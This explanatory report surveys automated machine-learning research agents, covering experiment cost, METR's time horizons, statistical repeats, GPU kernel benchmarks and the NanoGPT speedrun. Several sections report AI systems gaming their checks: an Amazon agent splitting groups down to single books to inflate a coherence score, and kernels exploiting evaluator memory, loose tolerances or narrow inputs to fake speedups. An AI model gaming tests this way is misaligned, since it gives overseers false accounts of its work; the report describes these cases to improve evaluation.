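# Where automated machine-learning research agents succeed, by experiment cost and task length

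## How a research agent works and what its experiments cost

Automated machine-learning research uses AI systems to run the experiments needed to improve other AI systems. A research agent is a language model that proposes, codes, runs and evaluates machine-learning experiments with little or no human help. The software around the model, called its harness, gives it tools, memory, computing power and rules for when to stop. Researchers have used these agents both for five-minute training runs on one graphics processor (GPU, the chip that does most machine-learning computation) and for jobs that occupy several GPUs for most of a day. The kind of experiment strongly affects what an agent can find out in a week and how much that costs.

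### One turn of the loop

Most research agents repeat a short cycle in which they edit one file, train a small model for five minutes, check one score, and keep or discard the edit. This cycle is best known from Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026).

*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026), a study of such loops at the Chinese company Tencent, gives a small example. The training code initially set weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls a model's internal numbers towards zero, to 0.2. The agent proposed 0.15 and wrote the edit. The harness then trained a model with the new value and computed its score. The score was no better, so the loop restored 0.2. It did keep increases to 0.25, then 0.30, then 0.35, and each accepted value became the baseline for the next attempt.

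When the model in training is a language model, the score is usually validation loss, the model's prediction error on held-out text (lower is better). Harnesses typically bar the agent from editing the evaluation script, because it might otherwise improve the score without improving the model. The simplest rule is to keep any change that beats the best score so far. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the loop on Amazon's book recommendations. Their more expensive system required a new score to beat the previous best by a set percentage.

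### Where software progress happens

Software progress means getting more out of the same hardware, through better pretraining, post-training or inference. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Researchers improve this stage by changing the model's architecture, the data, or the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model after each batch of data). Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) divides post-training by what the model learns from: worked examples, a model trained to predict people's preferences, or a program, such as a unit test, that checks the answer. Inference efficiency is how cheaply and quickly the finished model produces output. Engineers raise it with faster code or by storing the model's numbers in fewer bits.

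The cost of testing an idea differs greatly between pretraining, post-training and inference. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says in a note on measuring agents' optimisation ability that researchers may not know whether a new pretraining method works on a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on computing. It expects some gains in post-training and inference to be cheap to check. Some post-training work is still expensive. Verma worked on one or a few GPUs, but describes published frontier work as taking dozens of them for two weeks. In pretraining, researchers can run proxy experiments, which are small, cheap runs used to predict the results of a large one, but these only help if the gain carries over to the larger model.

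### Four properties that people run together

Descriptions of research tasks as "small" or "hard" tend to mix four things:

- Experiment cost is the computing cost of testing one idea once, apart from the cost of running the agent.
- Feedback latency is the time between starting an experiment and getting a usable result.
- Task horizon is how long the task would take a skilled person.
- Specification is how well the goal is fixed. A well-specified task has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can work out automatically.

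The computing an experiment uses, the time it takes and the clarity of its score can vary separately. A five-minute training loop uses little computing, finishes quickly and gives a clear score, but other experiments don't always combine all three. For example, a ten-minute run on 96 GPUs uses as much computing as a sixteen-hour run on one GPU, but finishes almost a hundred times sooner.

Research can also take people a long time when each experiment is short. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. A record run now takes under two minutes, but METR estimates that people work about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed. It based this estimate on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's analysis of the code changes. Most of that time is spent on ideas that fail. One contributor spent roughly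 three days trying about 30 ideas, of which one worked.

Amazon's two systems show that the cost of an experiment is separate from how well its goal is specified. One system was scored only on how often a customer's next purchase appeared among six recommended books, and its runs took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The other sorted books into groups that had to be coherent, pure in genre and large enough to browse. Its runs took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU, and each was about 760 times cheaper. The agent in this second system found it could raise the coherence score by dividing the catalogue ever more finely, until the deepest groups held single books. This is reward hacking, raising the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, and the low price of the runs did not prevent it. Chandran and colleagues added further criteria, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three at once.

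### How METR measures task horizon

The usual yardstick for task horizon is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it lacks reliable times it uses estimates. Agents then attempt the same tasks. A March technical note from METR (2026) puts the suite at about 230 tasks, with typically eight attempts at each, scored pass or fail. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and here slopes downwards, relates the chance of success to human time. One way to write it is:

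*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)*

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%, which happens when (t ÷ h)^b equals one quarter. A hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours if *b* is 1 and four hours if *b* is 2. METR (2026) acknowledges in a January note on the method's limitations that the 80% figure is not a fully separate measurement, since the curve has only these two parameters. When an agent gets better at very hard tasks, the curve can flatten and so lower its 80% horizon.

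An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks near its own horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for the models barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

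The larger limitation for research agents is that METR designed the tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria a computer can check. The tasks vary in length but are all well specified, so a long time horizon is weak evidence of how an agent would perform on loosely specified work. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this limitation. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

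### What an experiment's length does to a day's work

Two formulas give a feel for the difference between cheap and expensive experiments. The first counts attempts:

*experiments per day = parallel lanes × 24 hours ÷ (agent time + experiment time)*

A lane is a machine, or group of machines, that runs one experiment at a time. The second gives the price of success:

*cost per verified improvement = (repeats × experiment cost + token cost) ÷ share of ideas that survive*

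Token cost is the cost of running the language model for each idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes five minutes and $1 of tokens per idea, and that every experiment uses one GPU at $3 an hour. Suppose also that each idea gets eight repeats and one idea in ten survives. The experiments-per-day rows count single runs.

| | Five-minute experiment | Twelve-hour experiment |
|---|---|---|
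| Experiments per day, one lane | 144 | about 2 |
| The same, with an agent twice as fast | 192 | about 2 |
| Experiments per day, ten lanes | 1,440 | about 20 |
| Cost of one run | $0.25 | $36 |
| Cost per verified improvement | $30 | $2,890 |
| The same, with free tokens | $20 | $2,880 |
| The same, if two ideas in ten survive | $15 | $1,445 |

A faster or cheaper language model noticeably improves the five-minute loop but barely affects the twelve-hour one. Better judgement about which ideas to try halves the cost of both, which saves far more money in the twelve-hour loop. Extra lanes allow more attempts but do not shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last. Three dependent experiments, such as the three increases in weight decay, take half an hour in the five-minute loop and a day and a half in the twelve-hour one.

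Real runs are less tidy. Experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs on the NanoGPT speedrun, even though each training run was so short. The agents had 32 GPUs at their disposal throughout, and METR thinks they used them wastefully. (Its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which human work achieves as much improvement as an agent given the same money, counts computing and tokens together.)

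The share of ideas that survive also changes over time. In public logs from the agent system AutoSOTA, Ji and Ding found that 70% of changes helped in the first two iterations and 43% from the sixth onwards, while the average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. If every run costs the same, a given amount of improvement becomes about twenty times more expensive. To counter this, they had a model compare several proposals before running any of them, using a record of similar past attempts. Across 100 half-hour training experiments, this raised the average final improvement from 7.1% to 10.7%. The number of training runs was the same, but that budget did not include the extra model calls.

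### Why small gains need many repeats

Two training runs of the same model will get different scores even if only the random starting point and the order of the data change. A loop that keeps every new best score therefore collects lucky runs. If an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, it will still get about four new best scores on average by chance.

When METR set OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to work on the speedrun, both logged progress. METR then reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times, and the gains from both models disappeared. The speedrun's rules, in *modded-nanogpt*, require enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that a new record reaches the target loss.

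How many repeats are enough depends on the size of the gain relative to the noise. Verma gives the standard calculation:

*n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² ÷ Δ²*

Here *n* is the number of runs of each version, *σ* is the spread (standard deviation) between runs of the same version, and *Δ* is the true gain. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. In Verma's post-training experiments the spread was about 5 percentage points, so confirming a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs of each version, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99.

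Pretraining results vary less from run to run, but the gains are often tiny too. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) puts the spread at about 0.0036 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) for small language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a spread of about 0.008 nats for a model with 300 million parameters, based on only five runs. By Verma's formula, detecting a gain of 0.01 nats takes about two runs of each version with the lower spread and ten with the higher. Detecting a gain of 0.002 nats takes about 50 and 250 runs, respectively.

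Running 99 repeats of a new version on one machine takes a little over eight hours if each run lasts five minutes, and seven weeks if each lasts twelve hours. In the invented example above, going from 8 repeats to 99 raises the cost per verified improvement from $30 to about $260 for the short experiment, and from $2,890 to $35,650 for the long one. Few teams would pay $35,650 for a small gain, so on expensive experiments they must look for large effects or accept some false ones.

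Agents can reduce the number of runs they need by testing in stages. METR told its agents to explore with few runs and confirm promising ideas with eight. If ten ideas get one run each and the best two get eight more, the total is 26 runs, compared with 80 if every idea gets eight, but a good idea may be thrown out after one unlucky result. Reducing noise also helps, since cutting the spread to a third cuts the repeats needed to a ninth. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that, as part of its research loop, compares each gain with measured noise, runs it again from new random starts, and removes its own edits one at a time to see which of them matter. According to the paper, without such filtering, an agent that experiments faster only adds to over-claiming.

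### The hypothesis and what would count against it

This suggests that research agents make progress mostly on short, cheap, well-specified optimisation tasks. Success where experiments are expensive or the goal is loose would count against this hypothesis. So would failure where experiments are cheap and the goal is clear, because something other than cost and specification must then be holding the agents back.

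In runs of 9 to 19 hours, Amazon's agents reached 1.82 times the score of a system that engineers had spent four weeks tuning by hand. This work was expensive, so the result is evidence against the hypothesis that agents need cheap experiments. It doesn't test whether they also need a clearly specified goal, because the task had a single clear score. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 failed on the speedrun, which is about as cheap and clearly specified as language-model training gets. Newer models made real but modest gains on the same task, so the older models probably weren't capable enough. Early evidence on loosely specified goals favours the hypothesis. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

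Counting successes is not enough to determine where agents do well, for two reasons. First, researchers mostly test agents on cheap, clearly scored problems because they are practical to test on, so agents may have fewer successes elsewhere only because they have been tried less. Second, an agent whose ideas are equally good for short and long experiments would still produce about seventy times as many improvements a day from five-minute experiments as from twelve-hour ones. More computing power would narrow that gap, but it would help much less if the agent's ideas get worse when experiments are long or goals are vague. The success rate per idea therefore matters more than the number of successes.

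## Optimising GPU kernels and other code that is tested in minutes

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two matrices. Training or running a model means calling kernels repeatedly. Most researchers never write one, because PyTorch, the standard software library for machine learning, supplies ready-made kernels. A custom kernel can be faster, often because it moves less data. For example, if one kernel adds two arrays and another sets the negative results to zero, the GPU writes the intermediate array to memory and then reads it back. A "fused" kernel avoids this by doing both steps in one pass.

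Kernels suit research agents because the existing code serves as a reference. The harness feeds the same random inputs to the old and new versions, checks that the outputs agree, and times both. It allows a small tolerance, since doing the arithmetic in a different order changes the rounding. The score is simple:

*speedup = reference running time ÷ new running time*

One measurement takes seconds. If agents do best on short, cheap, well-specified tasks, they should do well here.

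### AlphaEvolve

The best-known results come from a Google DeepMind system that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*. It works as follows:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores.
2. The system draws a "parent" program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
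3. A Gemini model writes an edit to the parent. A fast model produces most of the edits and a stronger one contributes occasional better ideas.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with small tests so that bad candidates drop out early.
5. The program and its scores go into the database. Selection favours high scores but keeps a variety of designs.

The loop in Karpathy's *autoresearch* keeps only the current best version, while AlphaEvolve can return to a slower program with an unusual design. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of model samples rather than the millions its predecessor needed, so Google can use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single candidate.

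For kernels, Google used it to improve tiling, the way a large matrix multiplication is cut into blocks that suit the chip. The best block sizes depend on the shapes of the matrices, and engineers had written rules for choosing them. AlphaEvolve's rule made an important kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The gap between those two numbers follows from Amdahl's law:

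*share of total time saved = kernel's share of total time × (1 − 1 ÷ speedup)*

A 23% speedup cuts a kernel's running time by about 19%, so a 1% overall saving implies that this kernel took up roughly 5% of training time.

AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. That capacity would otherwise sit idle on machines that had run out of memory, for example, but still had free processors. AlphaEvolve sped up one configuration of FlashAttention, a heavily optimised kernel for the attention step in language models, by 32%. It also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, but this was less important because later design tools caught them too.

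Estimates of how much labour this saved differ. Novikov and colleagues say the kernel work took days where engineers would have needed several months, while the public announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the human effort at weeks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in chip design. It also reported that the system took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a job that had previously taken people months.

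These figures don't include the time spent setting up the problem. A test that runs in seconds may take much longer to design. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer it to valid solutions.

### KernelBench and METR's 2025 study

Google's engineers chose AlphaEvolve's problems, so its successes can't be used to estimate how often an agent would succeed on a typical kernel. The standard benchmark for measuring this is *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of 250 PyTorch workloads for a language model to speed up: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete networks. In the original results, taking the best attempt by any model gave an average speedup of just 1.05×.

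METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) showed that much of this weakness came from the set-up. METR removed 45 flawed tasks and added 14 based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. Its agent tried each task up to 300 times, eight attempts at a time, and built new attempts on the faster of the earlier ones. The models from the original study now reached 1.81×. Adding o3-mini, which OpenAI had just released, raised the best combined result to 2.01×.

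The agent cost up to $35 per task, or about 12 cents an attempt. Running the kernels made up only 2.5% of the cost with one model and 27% with another, whereas experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most of METR's speedrun runs. Cheaper language models therefore make kernel research much cheaper. METR calculated that optimising a program with o3-mini would pay for itself if the program then ran for more than 27 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Human engineers often cost thousands of dollars per kernel, which small projects could rarely justify.

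The agents were still far from expert level. They started from plain PyTorch, which is much easier to speed up than tuned code. METR estimated that frontier labs spend about five engineer-years optimising inference for each model architecture, around 100,000 times the resources its agents used. None of the agents' kernels was as sophisticated as FlashAttention 2, and the agents failed when METR asked them to adapt that kernel to new constraints.

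### Results in 2026

Within a year, an agent had beaten the best human entries in a kernel contest. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues continued to train an open model, gpt-oss-120b, while it worked on a single problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, generates 512 solutions, updates the model using their scores, and repeats this 50 times, for about $500. Ordinary reinforcement learning would try to raise the average score, but here only the best kernel matters. TTT-Discover therefore weights attempts by

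*weight = e^(βR) ÷ average of e^(βR)*

where *R* is an attempt's score and *β* sets how strongly training favours the top attempts.

TTT-Discover gives a model extra training and builds new attempts on promising earlier ones. Its kernel for TriMul, an operation used in protein-structure prediction, took 1,161 microseconds on an H100, against 1,371 for the best human contest entry. On the older A100, it took 2,198 microseconds against 4,531. When the same model generated as many solutions without the extra training or the reuse of earlier attempts, its best took 5,390 microseconds on the H100. The contest's organisers judged that TTT-Discover's kernel used a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better, fusing more operations and leaving the big matrix multiplication to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own library. On a second contest kernel, MLA-Decode, the method did not beat the top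 human entry.

*K-Search* (2026) then cut TriMul's runtime to 1,030 microseconds, which it measured on its own H100s with the contest's evaluator. In October, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reached 1,129 microseconds by training a small model during the search. *AdaExplore* (2026) compared agent-written kernels with expert code for three common language-model operations. The table gives speed relative to the best expert version in each comparison, so a value above 1 means the agent's kernel was faster.

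| Kernel | System | Speed relative to expert version |
|---|---|---|
| TriMul, A100 | Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 2.06× |
| RMSNorm (normalisation) | *AdaExplore* | 1.75× |
| TriMul, H100 | *K-Search* | 1.33× |
| MLA-Decode | Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 0.99–1.00× |
| Matrix multiplication | *AdaExplore* | 0.42× |
| Grouped-query attention | *AdaExplore* | 0.15× |

All six are quick to test and clearly scored, yet their results differ by more than a factor of ten. Much of the difference probably comes from how much room for improvement experts had left. Engineers have worked on matrix multiplication for decades, while far fewer people have tuned TriMul. This complicates the hypothesis, because fast feedback and a clear score were not enough where the existing code was already very good. A weak baseline can also make a result misleading. The attention kernel was 18 times faster than PyTorch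 but still 6.5 times slower than the expert version.

Agents may also lack knowledge of new hardware. In *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 wrote a matrix multiplication in CUDA, NVIDIA's low-level language, using outdated instructions. Its version in Triton, a higher-level language whose compiler chose the newer instructions, ran 4.5 times faster.

By May 2026, coding agents were writing prize-winning GPU kernels. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a first, a second and a third place in a contest with 245 submissions. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex wrote every line of the team's kernels. The first and third places were in categories for fully agent-made entries, so they do not show that agents beat human experts. On the broader benchmark in *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the leading model scored 0.38 out of 1 on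 CUDA tasks and 0.67 on other systems code.

Models do worse without a search loop. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models five independent tries at each KernelBench problem, with no feedback between tries. The best, GPT-5.5, averaged 0.88× PyTorch's speed, because its slow kernels lost more than its fast ones gained. It beat PyTorch on 52% of single operations, 65% of short chains and 32% of complete networks. Its average is not comparable with METR's 2.01×, because METR counted every failure as 1×, on the reasonable assumption that a user would keep the old code, while Zhang and colleagues counted slower kernels at their actual speed.

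*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, September 2026) tested GPT-5.6 on 56 single operations. GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91% of the operations, and 22 operations had verified improvements, with a median speedup of 1.235×. The best open-weight model tested got 30% correct. GPT-5.6 is the newest model in any of these comparisons, so the comparisons may understate what agents could do by the end of 2026.

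### How a fast test can mislead

In early 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented its "AI CUDA Engineer", which it said beat PyTorch on about 75% of operations, and advertised performance gains of 10 to 100 times. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports that outside analysts could not reproduce these gains, and that Sakana then admitted the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a number of cases the exploit let kernels avoid the correctness check. METR discarded a similar result from its own study because the kernel had apparently allocated new memory and received the block that still held the reference answer.

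Loose tolerances allow simpler failures. KernelBench accepted any output within a fixed distance of the right answer, 0.01 at the precision Agarwal and colleagues used. One of its problems has correct outputs of about 0.0000025, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. They found that all-zero outputs passed on 4 of 60 problems. One of their own kernels scored a 283× speedup after writing only 0.3% of its output. A less obvious fake, with a 1.741× speedup, was their best result for two days.

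Narrow test inputs can also let incorrect kernels pass. KernelBench drew its test numbers from between 0 and 1. For ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged whenever it had the test's shape. The kernel passed with a 374× speedup because the test contained no negative numbers.

Rerunning the measurement, which exposed the false gains in METR's speedrun study, does not help here. Those gains were noise, but a kernel that skips the work is fast every time. The test itself has to change, and researchers have made several repairs:

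- Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged the inputs. Its ReLU test now takes 7 milliseconds, up from 0.013, which makes real differences in speed easier to measure.
- Zhang and colleagues also test kernels on inputs that are larger, smaller or negative, and keep these tests hidden from the model.
- Agarwal and colleagues divide the error by the size of the correct answer and check how much of the output the kernel wrote.
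- Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), documents fake speedups of 50–120× on KernelBench and introduces a stricter benchmark that also covers the backward pass used in training.
- *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviews the fastest kernels in Sakana's archive one by one and rejects those that game the test or merely call PyTorch.

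A fairer baseline lowers published speedups more than ruling out cheating does. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.43× under the usual KernelBench rules and 0.88× under the stricter ones, and most of that fall came from the baseline. The usual rules leave PyTorch in a slow mode for multiplying matrices, although users can turn on a faster one with a single setting. On short chains of operations, that setting alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85×.

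Strict checks can also reject good work. Agarwal and colleagues found ten errors in their own measurements, two of which had hidden real improvements.

### From one kernel to a production system

A genuine speedup in one kernel may barely change the running time of the whole model. Agarwal and colleagues measured where the running time goes in seven workloads. In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, only 9–17% went to operations they thought an agent could plausibly improve. Most of the rest went to cuBLAS and FlashAttention. If an agent speeds up 39% of the improvable work by 1.235×, as GPT-5.6 did on the benchmark, total running time falls by about 1%, by Amdahl's law. For a recommendation model, the improvable share was as high as 58%, and they projected a saving of 8.6%.

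Gains could exceed the 1% estimate. It assumes that agents cannot improve the most heavily optimised kernels, but AlphaEvolve improved a matrix multiplication kernel and a version of FlashAttention at Google. Agents can improve less carefully tuned code much more. Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers.

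Production code also has requirements that a kernel test leaves out. A system that serves a trained model to many users at once has to group requests of different lengths, share out memory and pass data between GPUs. KernelBench tests one kernel on one GPU with inputs of a fixed shape. A kernel that passes can still cause problems in service. For example, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more peak memory than PyTorch, which could leave room for fewer requests. TTT-Discover's kernel stored numbers at a lower precision, which the contest allowed, but TriMul's organisers warned that this could make a full workload numerically unstable. *LLM4LLM* (2026) therefore treats KernelBench scores as supporting evidence and tests separately whether gains carry over to deployment.

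Google's engineers built much of this context into AlphaEvolve's task. For the tiling rule, they collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel and held back half of them for the final test. AlphaEvolve could change how the work was divided but not the mathematics, so it could not produce a wrong answer. The scheduling rule ran first in a simulator built from past data-centre records, and it could only rank machines already able to take the job. For FlashAttention, random tests guided the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input. AlphaEvolve's gains in production are therefore good evidence that agents can improve important systems once people have specified the problem well, but much weaker evidence that agents could specify the problem themselves.

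## Short training runs of small language models

A change to a training recipe alters the model itself, so researchers have to train a model to find out whether the change helped, whereas a new kernel only has to produce the same results faster. Most of the public evidence on agents testing such recipe changes on small language models comes from two projects, Karpathy's autoresearch and the NanoGPT speedrun.

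### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later headed AI at Tesla, released autoresearch in March 2026. Its code has three files that matter. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not touch it. The second holds the model, the optimiser and the training loop, and the agent may change any of it. The third contains plain-text instructions, which a person writes. The score is validation loss in bits per byte:

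*bits per byte = total loss on the held-out text, in nats ÷ (0.693 × number of bytes in that text)*

Dividing by bytes, and not by tokens (the word fragments a model reads), keeps scores comparable between models with different vocabularies.

Each run trains for five minutes, not counting start-up, so a change that slows down each training step has to compensate by improving the model more per step. The score also depends on the hardware, since the same code completes more training steps on a faster GPU. The time limit favors quick early progress, so a change that improves the five-minute score could still make the model worse after a long run.

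Karpathy then ran this kind of loop on nanochat, his open-source code for building a small chatbot, which is about 8,000 lines long (Analytics Vidhya, *Karpathy’s Autoresearch*, 2026). Kahn reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes worth keeping. The agent had worked on a 12-layer model. When Karpathy applied the changes to a 24-layer model, the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

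Most of the changes were repairs and adjustments. Nanochat normalises the vectors that its attention step compares, but the code lacked a multiplier to go with this. AI Productivity explains that the missing multiplier had left attention too diffuse. The agent also found a set of embeddings (learned vectors that stand for tokens) with no regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's numbers from growing too large. Other gains came from changes to the attention pattern, the optimiser's averaging settings and the model's starting values.

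The test on the larger model is good evidence that the gain from the set of changes was not just luck, because changes that scored well on a 12-layer model only by luck would not speed up a 24-layer one. The test doesn't show which of the 20 changes helped, since Karpathy's 11% improvement is for all of them together.

Some gains did not carry over even between small runs. One overnight session started with the best changes from an earlier session and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, where lower is better. But a 5% warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually at the start of training, no longer helped, and neither did random seed 137. No seed is inherently better than another, so the seed's earlier gain was luck. In the session report, which it wrote and posted on Karpathy's behalf, the agent described such findings as fragile.

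The loop also depends on the agent continuing to work. Karpathy complained that OpenAI's Codex, as it was then set up, could not run autoresearch properly. Another user found that GPT-5.4 did not follow an instruction to loop forever, while Claude Opus 4.6 worked for more than 12 hours and finished 118 experiments.

### Is it just AutoML?

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for better data, architectures and settings that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. In Bayesian optimisation, a standard AutoML method, a person lists the settings and their allowed ranges, and the program fits a statistical model to past results to choose the next combination to try. Many of the nanochat agent's changes were to numerical settings of this kind, and the critics argue that Bayesian optimisation would have found good values in fewer runs.

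Karpathy replied, in posts that Kahn quotes, that the agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. He called older methods of searching for architectures "totally useless by comparison". He has also conceded that the agent drifts towards something like ordinary tuning without specific instructions, and he briefly considered the name "autotune".

The missing attention multiplier supports Karpathy's view, because a Bayesian optimiser could have tuned that number only after someone had noticed it was missing and added it to the code. His second round gives clearer examples. He told the agent to look through the NanoGPT speedrun's code for ideas, and the time to GPT-2 level fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. The agent did a lot of further tuning, but it also wrote two new pieces of architecture: a "smear" gate, which passes information from each token to the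 next, and a "backout" connection, which lets the model subtract an earlier layer's output before it makes a prediction.

Both ideas came from the speedrun. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists them among the speedrun's 2025 improvements, worth roughly 1.5 and 2 seconds. The second round therefore shows that an agent can do things AutoML can't, such as reading someone else's code and adapting it to a different model. It doesn't show that the agent has good ideas of its own or settle whether agents are better at plain tuning. Testing the latter would require giving an agent and a Bayesian optimiser the same settings and number of runs.

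### The speedrun's rules and history

The NanoGPT speedrun began in May 2024 from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which took 45 minutes to train. Contestants must reach the same validation loss, 3.28, on a collection of web text called FineWeb, using eight H100 GPUs. They may change the architecture, the optimiser, the batch size and almost anything else except the stream of training data. For that reason, *modded-nanogpt* excludes a 2.77-minute run from early 2025 that split the text into different tokens. The organisers later banned extra compiler settings, which can save a few seconds of training but make compilation take more than half an hour.

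By March 2026, METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors, and the record time had fallen to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* used AI models to estimate the computation behind each record and found that most of the speedup came from needing less computation rather than running it faster. By early 2025, the record run already used only 0.73 billion tokens of text, down from 10 billion. The list of 2025 improvements also supports this, with machine-learning ideas saving about 19 seconds and engineering about 9.

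A METR researcher then went through every record with the help of Claude Code and graded how non-obvious each idea was:

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Using a library or tuning a setting | Upgrading PyTorch (13.1 to 12.0 minutes) |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Raising the batch size in three phases |
| Deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious one from another area | Giving pairs of adjacent tokens their own embeddings |
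| Breakthrough | New research that others widely adopt | The Muon optimiser (31.4 to 24.9 minutes) |

Shallow and moderate ideas together produced a 21-fold speedup, and all the deep ideas and breakthroughs multiplied that by only about 1.5. METR also sorted the records by origin and found that ideas imported directly from papers or libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6-fold. Switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool, cut the time by 30%, more than Muon did when it first appeared.

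These grades describe only the step that the contestant took. FlexAttention, for example, is sophisticated software that someone had to write before a contestant could import it. The speedrun's total also leaves out an idea's value elsewhere, such as Muon's later use in much larger models. Still, an agent that could only find, adapt and tune existing ideas could in principle have made most of the speedrun's progress. It would have had more trouble after the first 20 records, only one of which was an invention, compared with a third of those since.

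### Four records by agents

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four came from systems that teams had built specially for machine-learning research:

- Hiverge improved the way training is spread across GPUs and adjusted the gates on some connections between layers.
- Locus, from the company Intology, fused the steps that compute the loss into one kernel.
- Aster made a kernel read and write memory more efficiently.
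- Station, from Dualverse AI, raised the lowest learning rate and began training on shorter sequences. It also discovered that compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

METR graded all four agent records as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. If agents invented as often as the later contestants, in about one record in three, the chance of seeing no invention in four records would be (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. Even if half of all agent records were inventions, the chance would be about 6%. The data are therefore consistent with agents never inventing anything or inventing more often than people.

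When people and agents share credit for a record, METR doesn't know how closely the people directed the agents, how many attempts failed first, or how much computing the work took. A person may have supplied the idea, or may only have submitted the code.

### Results since April 2026

Agents have set several new records since METR's count. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that its system cut the speedrun time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, or 2.8%. By METR's estimate of 16 hours of human work per 1%, that improvement would take a person about 45 hours.

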